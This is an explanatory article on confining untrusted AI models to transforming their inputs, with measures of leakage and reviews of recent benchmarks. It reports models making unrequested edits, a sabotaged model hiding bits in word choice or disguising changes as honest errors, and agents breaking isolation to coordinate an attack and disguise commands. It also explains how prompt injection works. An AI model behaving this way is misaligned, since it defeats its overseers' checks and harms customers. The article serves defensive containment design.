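# Restricting AI systems to transforming their inputs: how to set it up, how to check it, and which risks it reduces

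## What it means for an output to add nothing to its inputs

Input-only use lets an organisation use an AI model without having to trust it. The organisation gives the model some material and an instruction, such as to summarise the material or translate it into French, and accepts the output only if it adds nothing to those inputs. The approach suits transformation tasks, in which the material and instructions together determine the content of a correct answer. Summarising a contract is a transformation task, but advising a client whether to sign it is not, because good advice draws on knowledge from outside the contract.

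People use this restriction on untrusted models, meaning models that may pursue aims their users do not share, or that somebody may have tampered with. Such a model could give subtly bad advice, and the user might have no way to tell. Restricting it to rewriting its inputs leaves it less room to do harm. How much less depends on what "nothing else enters" means, and the phrase has several meanings that allow different outputs on real tasks.

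### A thousand notices a day

Suppose a security firm investigates break-ins for its customers. Its analysts write a 300-word incident report on each case, and an untrusted model turns each report into a 100-word notice for the customer. The firm sends 1,000 notices a day. Some reports contain an access key, a string that lets anyone who has it into a computer system. The analysts need the key in the report, but no notice may reveal it. Assume the key is one of 2¹²⁸ equally likely strings.

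The report and the instructions ought to shape the notice. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, also shape it. So does chance, because a language model usually picks each next word or piece of a word at random from a range of likely ones. The same report can therefore produce different notices on different runs. Memory of earlier reports, or tools such as web search, may also affect the notice.

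The firm can withhold memory and tools and fix the random draws itself, but it can't withhold the weights, because the model can't run without them. The weights encode the model's knowledge of English and of how to word a polite notice, along with anything else that training or a saboteur put there. Since the weights always influence the output along with the report and the instructions, "adding nothing" can at most mean that they affect the wording but not the content. Even then, the model can still choose between outputs that would all count as correct, such as a notice that says "customers" and one that says "clients".

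### Adding and disclosing

The model can put something in the notice that isn't in the report, such as an invented culprit, a link to a fraudulent website, or a phrase that will trigger another program that processes the customer's mail. It can also disclose something in the report that should have stayed there, above all the key. A safeguard against one of these failures may not work against the other. An analyst who compares each notice with its report will catch the invented culprit but not the disclosed key, because the key is in the report. Deleting the key before the model reads the report protects the key but doesn't stop the model from inventing a culprit.

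*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) draws a similar distinction for ordinary programs. It considers a customer who runs somebody else's program, the "service", on private data. The service may do its job wrongly, or it may leak the data to the service's owner. Incorrect outputs are evidence of the first failure, but a leak generally leaves no sign. The confinement problem is how to run the service so that it cannot leak. Lampson lists several ways it could. A service with memory can store the data and hand it over when its owner next calls it. The service can also write the data to a file that its owner collects later, encode data in the amount of its bill, or vary the load it puts on the computer, which another program can observe. Lampson called routes like the last one covert channels, meaning routes that carry information although nobody intended them for communication.

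Some of Lampson's remedies apply to the notices almost unchanged. A confined program must have no memory from one call to the next. Otherwise the model could read a key in one customer's report and later work it into another customer's notice. Lampson also proposed masking, a rule that the caller must determine everything the program feeds into its outward channels. Where masking is impractical, the caller can limit how much the channels carry. He estimated that a suitably restricted form of bill would cut the leak through billing to a few bits or tens of bits, and that eliminating it would take far more drastic steps.

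His remark about evidence needs some care when the service is a language model. Anyone can see a leak if a key is printed in the middle of a notice, but the choice of synonyms can hide a message that didn't come from the inputs without making any statement incorrect. The firm therefore has to consider visible and hidden forms of both leaks and additions.

### Three promises that come apart

The firm might promise its customers faithfulness, which means that the report supports every statement in the notice. In principle, anyone with both documents can check this. But faithfulness doesn't limit which supported statements the model includes or how it words them.

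The restriction might instead guarantee noninterference, which means that changing a protected source makes no difference to what an observer sees. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines this property for a machine whose users issue commands and see outputs. One group of users does not interfere with a second group if, for every possible sequence of commands, removing the first group's commands leaves the outputs the second group sees unchanged. *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies* (Rushby, 1992) expresses the same idea by saying that no action on one side can affect what the other side later sees.

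For the notices, the protected source is the key. If the key is replaced with any other key while the rest of the report, the instructions, the weights and the random draws stay the same, the notice must be identical. Testing a few replacement keys can show that this requirement fails but cannot prove that it holds, because it covers all 2¹²⁸ keys. It is easier to use information-flow control to keep the key from the model, by labelling data and blocking the flows that the labels forbid.

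Noninterference is a strict property, but it doesn't rule out every leak. It covers only the outputs that the analysis includes. If notices arrive later when the key begins with a 7, the customer sees the delay, but comparing the texts won't detect it. Goguen and Meseguer also set aside cases where someone infers unauthorised information from authorised information. For example, a notice that names the maker of the breached device can satisfy noninterference with respect to the key. But if that maker begins every key with the same four characters, a reader who knows this can infer those characters from the notice.

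The firm also cannot require noninterference with respect to the whole report, since a notice that did not depend on the report would be useless. Smith's *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* gives two everyday examples of this problem. An election has to publish a tally that depends on secret votes, and a password checker reveals something about the password each time it rejects a wrong one. Problems like these led researchers to ask how much secret information an output reveals, rather than whether it reveals any.

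The promise about capacity is that at most *k* bits reach the reader, whatever they are about. A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Capacity is the largest number of bits an output can carry, including those from free choices that the other two promises can miss.

Free choices became a security question through arms control. In systems for verifying a nuclear test-ban treaty, the host country would decrypt each outgoing message to check that it held only the agreed content. In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons (1985) explained how a message could pass this inspection and still carry extra information. If two encrypted forms decrypt to the same approved text, the choice between them gives one more bit to a receiver who can tell the forms apart, and the host cannot find that bit by reading the text.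 Simmons had posed the puzzle in 1983 as the prisoners' problem, in which two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape in innocent-looking letters but may write to each other only if the warden can read everything. In the two digital signature schemes he examined, a signed message could carry a hidden message of the same length as the open one.

The prisoners' problem arises in the notices whenever two wordings would both be acceptable. The table lists five ways the arrangement could turn out if the firm has promised at most 10 bits per notice.

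| What happens | Report supports every statement | Key makes no difference | At most 10 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text; an accurate notice quotes the key | yes | no | no |
| Free text, with the key deleted beforehand; the model invents a culprit | no | yes | no |
| Free text, with the key deleted beforehand; an accurate notice carries a message from the weights in its synonyms | yes | yes | no |
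| A choice of two fixed sentences, both true; the model picks according to the key | yes | no | yes |
| A choice of two fixed sentences, with the key deleted beforehand; the model picks the false one | no | yes | yes |

The third row is probably the most worrying. A firm that strips out secrets and then checks every statement has done what most people would think of doing, but the channel is still open. The theory of secure steganography, the hiding of messages in ordinary-looking text, deals with whether an inspector could spot the message, but the channel's capacity is the same whether or not the inspector could.

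### Bits, entropy and the number of possible outputs

One bit picks out one of two equally likely possibilities, and five bits pick out one of 32. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the rare ones carry more information, because they are more surprising. An outcome of probability *p* carries log₂(1/*p*) bits. Entropy is the average of this quantity over all the outcomes:

H(Y) = Σ P(y) · log₂(1/P(y))

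Suppose that for some report the model picks one of four acceptable notices with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. These notices carry 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits, so the entropy, which is their probability-weighted average, is 1.75 bits. If the four notices were equally likely, the entropy would be 2 bits, the maximum for four notices. In general, the entropy of a choice among N outputs is at most log₂ N.

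Conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about one thing once another is known. Let Y be the notice, X the report and T the task instructions. Then H(Y | X, T) is the average uncertainty about the notice for somebody who has already read the report and the instructions. It is zero if those two determine every word of the notice. It seems to measure exactly what the firm wants to measure, which is the part of the output that the inputs do not account for.

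The ceiling log₂ N applies here too, and we can calculate it without knowing anything about how the model usually behaves. Suppose a check reliably rejects every incorrect notice, and a correct notice has 30 places where either of two words would do. Then there are 2³⁰ acceptable notices, a little over a billion, so each can carry at most 30 bits. A thousand notices a day can carry up to 30,000 bits. Five notices can carry the whole key if the same receiver sees all five.

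If nothing rejects incorrect notices, the ceiling is much higher. A string of 100 words from a vocabulary of 10,000 can take 10,000¹⁰⁰ forms, so it can carry up to about 1,329 bits. Most of those strings are gibberish, but an untrusted model could still produce them, so N has to count every output that the arrangement lets through, including outputs that no honest model would produce.

Smith's formulas imply that an output with N possible forms can raise an attacker's chance of guessing a secret in one try by a factor of at most N. A 30-bit notice has at most 2³⁰ possible forms, so it can raise the chance of guessing the key from 1 in 2¹²⁸ to at most 1 in 2⁹⁸.

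Developers can also keep such a promise without shrinking the set of possible outputs. A theorem in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) compares the model's output probabilities with those of a reference source. Suppose that, whichever message the model is sending, no output is more than R times as likely as it would be under the reference. Then the output carries at most log₂(R + 1) bits about the message, by steganography or any other means. With R equal to 7, that is 3 bits, however many notices are possible. The theorem bounds only what the model adds beyond the reference, so developers still need a reference they can trust.

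### Why conditional entropy alone misleads

H(Y | X, T) can be zero even when a great deal is wrong, so an estimate close to zero is not enough to approve the model without considering N.

Suppose the firm turns off the random draws, so that the same report and instructions always produce the same notice. H(Y | X, T) is then exactly zero. It stays zero if the model copies the key into the notice, since the key is part of X. It also stays zero if a saboteur has trained the model to end every notice with a link to a fraudulent website, because somebody who knows how the model behaves can predict the link.

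The firm does not know how the model behaves, so it can reasonably treat the weights as uncertain, which makes the entropy positive. The entropy's value then depends on the probability assigned to each possible kind of tampering, and nobody has a sound basis for those probabilities. The upper bound of log₂ N can be calculated without them.

Conditional entropy can also be high when the output carries no hidden message. If a model flips a fair coin to choose a word from each of the 30 pairs, its output has a conditional entropy of 30 bits but carries no message. Smith makes the same point about programs with random behaviour, whose outputs can have positive entropy even when nothing has leaked. Researchers therefore usually measure a leak by mutual information, which is how much seeing the output reduces uncertainty about the secret.

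Mutual information is an average, so it can hide a rare but severe leak. Smith compares two programs, restated here for the 128-bit key. The first prints the entire key whenever the key's last three bits are all zero, and otherwise prints the same harmless text. The second always prints the last 17 bits. Measured by mutual information, the first leaks about 16.2 bits and the second leaks 17, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first reveals the whole key one time in eight, while the second leaves an attacker with a 1 in 2¹¹¹ chance of guessing the rest.

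Counting possible outputs ranks the two programs correctly. The program that sometimes prints everything has about 2¹²⁵ possible outputs, so it can leak at most about 125 bits, compared with 17 for the other. Smith proposed measuring leakage by the attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try. For a deterministic program and a secret whose values are all equally likely, his measure is exactly log₂ N, where N is the number of possible outputs.

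### Results that the input implies but nobody knew

A deeper problem with saying that a deterministic function adds nothing is that its output can let readers do things they could not do with the input alone. Suppose a report contains a large number from a customer's RSA public key, and the model factors it and prints the two prime factors in the notice. RSA is a widely used encryption scheme, and anyone who has those factors can work out the matching private key. The factors follow from the number, so H(Y | X, T) is zero. The statement is faithful, and a reader can confirm it with one multiplication. Noninterference with respect to the access key also holds, because the factors don't depend on that key. Yet everyone who reads the notice can now decrypt the customer's traffic.

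Classical information theory cannot register the change, because its observers have unlimited computing power. An observer like that already had the factors as soon as the number appeared. The formal version of this idea is the data processing inequality: no computation on X can increase the information that X carries about anything else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited observer with one who can use only a given family V of prediction methods. The usable information that X holds about Y is then the improvement in that observer's best predictions of Y on seeing X:

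I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V is the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve, and ∅ stands for seeing nothing. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V contains methods for reading ordinary language but none for breaking codes, an encrypted message has almost no usable information about its subject, and decrypting it creates plenty. The data processing inequality rules out such an increase in mutual information.

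*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument with examples that include mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms without outside information, and AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of its games and no human data. The paper also proves a result about pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random seed into a long string that looks random. By the classical measure, the string has no more entropy than the seed, but for any observer limited to a realistic (polynomial) amount of computing time, its entropy is close to its full length. The amount of information in a text therefore depends partly on how much computing its reader can do.

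This matters for input-only use because an AI model applies a lot of computation to whatever it reads. Factoring is an extreme case, and simpler ones seem more likely in practice. A report might mention a software version in one paragraph, an open network port in another and a delayed repair in a third. A notice that combines the three into a way back into the system would help an intruder, even though it contains only information from the report.

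The firm cannot simply forbid derived results, because customers will want some of them, such as the duration of an outage when the report gives its start and end times. Faithfulness, noninterference and conditional entropy treat this subtraction and the factoring alike. Usable information distinguishes them, because for a reader who can subtract but cannot factor, printing the duration adds none and printing the factors adds a lot. But to apply that measure the firm would have to know what its readers can compute, and some results that readers could not reach alone are welcome. So the firm's instructions still have to specify which operations the model may perform on the facts it is given. If the instructions fail, limited capacity offers some protection. Each prime factor of a 2,048-bit RSA number is typically about 1,024 bits long, so a notice with 30 bits of freedom has no room for one.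 The notice does have room for a short conclusion that the model may be the first to reach, such as whether a stolen password still works, which takes only one bit.

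## Choosing a task that can be held to its inputs

The simplest way to restrict an untrusted model is to give it a narrower task. Instead of asking for a free-text notice, as it has been doing, the security firm could ask the model to pick five sentences from the report or fill in a form. The task largely determines how many outputs are correct and how well anyone can check them. If only a few outputs are correct and a check rejects all the others, the model has little room to misbehave, whatever its aims.

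### Nine tasks, from selecting sentences to free rewriting

The table lists nine transformation tasks, roughly from easiest to hardest to control. The last column shows what the firm would lose if it allowed only that task and those above it.

| Task | Correct outputs | What a checker can compare | What the firm gives up by stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting sentences | Several reasonable selections | Whether each sentence appears word for word in the report | Any reordering, so events stay in the order the analyst wrote them |
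| Sorting | One if the rule is explicit, many if it takes judgement | Whether the same items appear before and after, and in the right order | Facts taken out of their sentences, for example to go in a database |
| Filling fields | Usually one value per field | Each value with the passage it came from | Whole documents in a new layout |
| Converting formats | One, apart from details such as spacing | The data that a program extracts from both files | Software in a new programming language |
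| Translating code that has tests | Very many programs | The results of both programs on the same tests | Corrections to prose |
| Copy-editing | A few ways to correct each error | Each edit with a list of permitted edits | Customers who read another language |
| Translating prose | Many wordings of each sentence | Each sentence with its original, if the checker knows both languages | Shorter documents |
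| Summarising | Many wordings and many choices of what to include | Each statement with the source | A new tone or structure for a different audience |
| Free rewriting | Practically unlimited | Each statement with the source, though tone and emphasis have no reference | Nothing on this list |

The table's order is rough, because a task can have many correct outputs and still be easy to check. Programmers can write the same program in many ways, so translating code leaves more free choices than copy-editing does, but tests can check the program's behaviour automatically. A firm can keep the table's order if it worries mainly about mistakes, but it should put copy-editing above code translation if it worries mainly about hidden messages.

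The model has some choice even in the first two tasks. It can select five sentences from a 20-sentence report in 15,504 ways. A program can confirm that the sentences come from the report but not that they are the right five, so the firm has to assume that the model might send any of these selections. Ten events have 3,628,800 possible orders. Only one is correct if the firm wants the events in chronological order, but an analyst could defend many if the firm wants the most serious first.

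When a task has exactly one correct output and a program can check it, a program can often produce it too. Sorting events by time, for example, doesn't require an untrusted model. The model is most useful when the task requires an understanding of language and checking the output requires much less of it. Finding when an outage started in a rambling report means reading the whole report. If the model must also cite the passage it used, a text search can confirm that "14:20" appears there, and a person can read just that passage to see whether the outage started or ended at 14:20.

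The firm can sometimes replace a task with one higher in the table. For example, the model could fill in the affected device, the start and end times and the action the customer should take, and an ordinary program could insert these into a notice that a person wrote in advance. Customers would get a duller notice that doesn't explain anything the form has no field for.

None of the checks in the table protects the access key, since the key is part of the report.

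### Telling the model to change nothing else

The tasks lower in the table are more useful, so the firm may prefer to allow one of them and instruct the model to change only what the task requires. Experiments with essays, grammar correction and code suggest that such instructions help but that models often don't follow them fully.

*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had revised their essay after receiving comments from an expert. The researchers gave the first drafts to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked for five kinds of revision: a general revision, a "minimal" one, a grammar correction, a completion from the first paragraph and an expansion. They measured changes in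 meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The students' own revisions moved the essays a short way in various directions, while the models' general revisions moved them further and mostly in the same direction.

Some conclusions changed even when the researchers asked only for grammar corrections. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The new sentence is grammatical, so a reader who saw only that version would have no reason to suspect a change. A similar swap in an incident notice could lead a customer to believe that the intruder had reached the backups but not the live data, when the reverse was true.

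The study is weaker evidence about strict instructions than its abstract suggests. The grammar prompt only asked the model to revise the essay for grammar, and the "minimal" prompt asked it to rewrite the essay at a similar length. Neither prohibited other changes. In the main experiments, the models also received the experts' comments, which covered claims and evidence as well as wording. Without those comments, grammar revisions changed the essays very little. On one embedding, the average shift was 0.039 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.051 for GPT-5 mini, compared with 0.347 and 0.240 for the "minimal" rewrites. The narrow request therefore made a large difference, but a small average shift can still include a few reversed conclusions, because swapping two words may be enough to reverse one.

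Research on grammar correction has tested prompts that explicitly prohibit rewriting. Human annotators mark the edits that each sentence in a test set needs, and a program compares these with the model's edits. Precision is the share of the model's edits that the annotators also made, and recall is the share of the annotators' edits that the model made. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (Karpo and Chernodub, 2026) tested seven models, the strongest of which were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With a plain request to correct errors, one of those three had a precision of 58% and a recall of 51%. When the prompt demanded minimal edits and prohibited rewriting and paraphrasing, its precision rose to 70%, but its recall fell to 31%, meaning it missed more of the real errors. The other 30% of its edits still did not match the annotators' edits, although some may have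 been acceptable alternatives.

Karpo and Chernodub also tried listing 25 permitted kinds of correction in the prompt, which helped Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro but not most of the other models. For containment, the list would be more useful in the checker, where a program could reject any other kind of edit whether or not the model followed its instructions. The models also made fewer needless edits when one prompt contained many sentences. But the firm shouldn't put several customers' reports into one prompt, for the same reason it doesn't give the model memory.

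Another remedy is to run the model several times and keep only the edits that enough of the outputs share. Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) found in *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction* that this reduces needless edits in several languages. Voting removes changes that a model makes only occasionally, but a tampered-with model could make the same unwanted change every time, and the vote would keep it.

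In code, tests are a strong check on behaviour but hardly limit what else a program contains. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) planted one or two small bugs in each of 400 short Python functions, so they knew the smallest possible repair, which never changed more than two lines. GPT-5.4 repaired one single-line bug by deleting five lines and adding 60, and its version passed all five of the function's tests. The new code checked and converted inputs in ways that no test required. This looks like misplaced diligence, but a saboteur would also have a good place to put something harmful in 60 unrequested lines.

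Zhu and colleagues then told the models to "keep as much of the original code as possible". This reduced the average share of a function changed beyond what the repair needed from 19.5% to 13.1%. GPT-5.5, at a high reasoning setting, went from 29.9% to 15.9%, while Claude Opus 4.7 made few needless changes with or without the instruction. Choosing a different model can therefore matter more than rewording the prompt. These measurements depend on knowing the smallest repair. A translation into another programming language has no smallest repair to compare against, because every line is new, so the firm would have to rely on the tests and on people reading the code.

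### The round-trip test

Measuring the damage a model does to a document usually requires a correct answer to compare with, and experts have to write one for each task. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, avoided this by pairing each edit with its inverse. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, works as follows:

1. The researchers take a real document, such as a non-profit organisation's accounting ledger.
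2. They ask the model for a reversible edit, such as splitting the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense.
3. In a new session, with no memory of the first, they give the model those files and ask for the inverse edit, which is to merge them into one ledger in order of date.
4. A program breaks the original and the reconstruction into their parts and scores their similarity from 0 to 100%. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each count for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%.
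5. The reconstruction becomes the starting document for the next round trip, with a different pair of edits.

A perfect model would score 100% after any number of round trips. The main experiment used ten round trips, or 20 interactions, on documents from 52 professional domains, including crystallography, music notation and recipes. It covered 19 models: 12 from OpenAI, two each from Anthropic and Google, and one each from Mistral, xAI and Moonshot. The three best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, scored 80.9%, 73.1% and 71.5% at the end. These three degraded about 25% of the content on average, compared with about 50% across all 19 models.

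Laban and colleagues considered a model ready for a domain if it scored at least 98% after 20 interactions. Python code was the only domain where most models (17 of the 19) reached that level. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it in only 11 of the 52 domains.

The firm's notices involve one step, not 20, so the scores after a single round trip are more relevant. For the three best models, these were between 94% and 97%. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test with little human checking, and says that production systems can reduce the damage by verifying the work along the way. If the firm needs a reformatted report, a summary and a French version, the longer runs suggest producing each from the analyst's original where possible, because errors accumulate when one output becomes the next input. Shorter documents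 also help. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000.

A few round trips, each losing at least ten points, accounted for about 80% of the total damage, while in many others the reconstruction was nearly perfect. Weaker models mostly deleted content, and the strongest mostly altered it in place. Counting the ledger's entries would catch a deleted entry but not a changed amount.

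Some tasks are easy to check but hard for models to do. In an analysis of one model, GPT-5.2, splitting, merging and classifying caused more damage than local changes to text. But a program can easily check a split ledger, because every entry must appear exactly once and unchanged. The firm can still use models for such tasks, even though models often fail at them, provided that it runs the check and is able to repeat the work or do it by hand.

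### What the inverse step can hide

The round-trip test misses any change in the first step that the second step undoes. Suppose the model translates a report into French and adds a sentence blaming an employee, then leaves that sentence out when it translates the French back into English. The reconstruction matches the original and gets a perfect score, but anyone who reads the French version will see the accusation.

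Laban and colleagues argue that mistakes will rarely cancel out like this, because models are partly random and don't make errors that systematically cancel. That is reasonable for accidental mistakes, but not for an untrusted model that performs both steps. Such a model may be able to recognise its own addition from the text, even with no memory of the first session.

If a trusted model did the return translation, the added sentence would probably survive and lower the score. A message hidden in the choice of synonyms would probably be lost without lowering the score, because two French words with the same meaning often become the same English word. The round trip can therefore detect some added content, but it is a poor test for hidden messages.

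A model can also score well by doing less than the instruction requires, because a half-finished edit is easier to reverse. Laban and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to judge whether models had attempted the edits, and it classified 16.7% of the steps as only partly carried out. The method also needs an edit with a definite inverse. It can't test a request such as making a notice more reassuring, because many results would satisfy the request and no instruction could specify how to restore the original. The method therefore can't cover much of the bottom of the table, where the firm would most need a test.

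### Why general similarity scores are a poor substitute

DELEGATE-52 needed a separate scoring program for each of its 52 domains. An organisation might want to use a general similarity score instead, so Laban and colleagues compared several with their own scores. They focused on about 4,600 cases where the reconstruction's length was within 20% of the original's, because any method can detect that half a document is missing.

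The best general method was to ask GPT-5.4 how close the two documents were in meaning. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the specialised scores and accounted for about 22% of the variation. Methods that compare characters or sequences of words did slightly worse. They tended to penalise harmless changes in wording, while embeddings and AI judges tended to give high scores to documents that looked similar but contained serious errors. Scoring a flawed document too highly is the more dangerous mistake for the firm, since a notice with one wrong date looks almost the same as the correct one.

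The specialised programs avoid this by comparing the facts and ignoring how the document expresses them. The score falls sharply if a recipe's 200 grams of butter becomes 800 grams, but stays the same if it becomes 0.2 kilograms. That is sensible for measuring damage, but it leaves the AI system free to choose the unit, and that choice could carry a hidden bit. A stricter program could require the original unit.

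### How newer models compare

The models in these experiments are no longer the newest, and progress has been fast. GPT-4o scored 14.7% on DELEGATE-52, and GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released 16 months later, scored 71.5%. *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent systems on a related problem, making precise edits to Microsoft Word documents. Each of its 642 tasks comes with a reference document, and a program checks that the requested change is there and that certain other properties of the document are unchanged.

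Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running the Opus 5 model, passed 87.1% of the tasks. Three human participants averaged 82.8%, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 passed 66.7%, and the other six systems passed between 44.5% and 61.8%. Opus 5 rarely changed things it should have left alone. Of the 59 valid documents in which it made an error, the researchers classified four as having changes in the wrong place and one as having an unrequested change. More often, it made the requested change with a wrong setting or structure.

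This is encouraging for narrow editing tasks, but it doesn't show that the rest of a document is unchanged. The program checks only the properties that the researchers listed for each task, so it could miss a change elsewhere. The documents were also artificial, and most tasks asked for a single edit. In some equations, Opus 5 inserted an invisible character that didn't affect how they looked on the page. The researchers found it in the saved files. There is no sign that it meant anything, but a firm that checked only the printed page would have missed it.

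### Honest mistakes as cover for deliberate ones

Honest mistakes matter for containment even when each one does little harm, because they make deliberate changes harder to detect. Suppose a well-behaved model gets a fact wrong in 3% of the firm's notices, or about 30 of the 1,000 it writes each day. A model that somebody has tampered with makes the same honest mistakes but also deliberately alters one notice a day. The daily number of honest mistakes typically varies by about five in either direction, so nobody would notice an increase from 30 to 31. Even if the firm audited every notice and knew the honest error rate exactly, the extra errors would take about four months to add up to twice the normal random variation in the cumulative total.

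An auditor might find the altered notice on the first day and still learn little from it, because it would look like the other 30 faulty notices. If honest mistakes affected only one notice in 100,000, the firm would expect one about every 100 days. A deliberate change every day would stand out within a week, and the firm could investigate each error as a possible attack.

The errors that matter here are those that remain after checking. A task that models often get wrong can still be a good choice if a program catches nearly all the errors, because the program also catches deliberate changes of the same kind. A task with fewer errors but no reliable check may make it easier for a model to pass off deliberate changes as mistakes. The ceiling of 30 bits per notice holds only if a check rejects every incorrect notice, so tolerating errors also raises that ceiling.

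The pattern of errors may not reveal a saboteur either. Somebody who wanted to misuse the model without attracting attention would probably have it work well nearly all the time and occasionally fail badly. Laban and colleagues found much the same pattern in models where, as far as anyone knows, there was no sabotage.

A consistent slant in the notices, such as regularly playing down the customer's losses, could come from ordinary training or from tampering, even though honest mistakes might be expected to point in different directions. Abdulhai and colleagues found that models from three companies all pushed the students' essays towards support for self-driving cars. They suggest that training models to please people may be the cause.

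The firm could estimate the honest error rate by giving the same reports to a model it trusts. But a trusted model is often older or less capable, and so likely to make more mistakes. The estimate would then be too high, and the firm might mistake deliberate changes for honest errors.

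## Limiting and labelling the information the model can use

A narrow task limits what a correct notice can say, but any information the model receives can still influence the choices it makes while writing, including those the task leaves open and no check will reject. The firm therefore needs to control what information the model receives.

### Isolating each task

The simplest arrangement is to start a new session for every report. The model receives the report and the instructions, returns a notice, and keeps nothing. It has no tools and no network connection. An ordinary program fetches the report and sends the notice, so the model needs no access to the firm's files or mail. Small additions to the report and instructions are also inputs. A file name may contain another customer's name, and some chat systems add the date or facts about the user to every prompt.

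It is easy to make mistakes when isolating AI systems from each other, even though the requirement is simple to state. In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well tens of thousands of agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, could exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but some communicated with each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, traces the failure to a package repository, a store of software that the agents could install. The repository didn't keep its users' activity separate, so agents noticed traces of each other's downloads. One agent set up a message board there, using only the permissions that agents needed to install packages. Over about five days, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging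 Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The firm's model couldn't have done this, because it can't install anything. But the software around it may share a cache, a log or a folder of temporary files between sessions, and any of these could unintentionally carry information from one session to another. The firm can put a random string in one report and search for it in everything that later sessions receive. It can also ask a tester to try to pass a message between two sessions, using any access that the model or the surrounding software has. The second test matters more, since a well-behaved model doing its job would never have revealed the problem with the package repository. Even if the tester fails, the isolation may still have gaps, and a software update can open new ones.

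The firm should also keep its records where the model can't change them. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. Few developers seem to guard against this. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found little mention of records that would reveal tampering.

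Isolation does not protect the model against malicious instructions inside a report. Analysts paste log entries and phishing emails into their reports, so an intruder may have written part of the text. The intruder could use one of those emails to instruct the model to add a link to the notice. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material that the model was only supposed to process.

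### Labels for secrecy and trust

Information-flow control tracks material that has to go into the AI model. Many of its rules come from a framework that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1976. Every piece of data carries a label, and the labels form a lattice, an ordering that shows which way data may move. Any two labels have a join, the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

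A small lattice can cover both secrecy and trust. Data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. It may move from public to secret and from trusted to untrusted, but not back. Combining a trusted secret with an untrusted public web page therefore gives an untrusted secret. A more detailed label lists the people who may read the data and the people who may have written it. When two documents are combined, only people on both lists of readers may read the result, and anyone on either list of writers may have contributed to it.

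Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply these rules to AI agents as follows:

1. A program labels each item as it enters. For an email, it can take the sender and recipients as the permitted readers.
2. Anything made from several items gets the join of their labels. It is hard to tell which parts of a prompt a model used, so the reply gets the join of the labels of everything in the prompt.
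3. Before the agent acts, a program compares the labels with a policy. One rule allows an action with serious consequences only if trusted data alone led to it. Another allows data to go only to people who may read it.

Suppose Ana asks an AI assistant to summarise two emails about an incident and send the summary to Carla, a colleague. Ben, another colleague, wrote one of the emails, and Dev, who works for an outside supplier, wrote the other. Both addressed their emails to Ana and Carla, but Dev's contains a hidden instruction to send the summary to Dev as well.

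| Item | Who may read it | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's request | Anyone | Trusted |
| Ben's email | Ana, Ben, Carla | Trusted |
| Dev's email | Ana, Carla, Dev | Untrusted |
| The summary | Ana, Carla | Untrusted |

If the assistant obeys Dev's instruction, the policy blocks the message, because Dev may not read Ben's email or anything made from it. This works without detecting that the instruction is an attack.

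Sending the summary to Carla passes the rule about readers but can fail the rule about trust. The assistant read Dev's email before proposing to send the summary, so the proposal also gets the untrusted label, and the policy blocks the message even though Ana asked for exactly that.

### Keeping decisions away from untrusted text

The message to Carla would have been allowed if the assistant had already decided to send it when the first untrusted text arrived. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed a design that makes this possible with two models. A privileged model has tools but reads only trusted text, while a quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes requests between them.

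In Ana's case, the controller fetches the emails at the privileged model's request, stores them, and returns only a name for them, such as VAR1. The privileged model then requests a summary of VAR1, which the quarantined model writes and the controller stores as VAR2. The privileged model instructs the controller to send VAR2 to Carla, and the controller fills in the text. Dev's instruction may affect the summary, but it never reaches the model that chooses the recipient.

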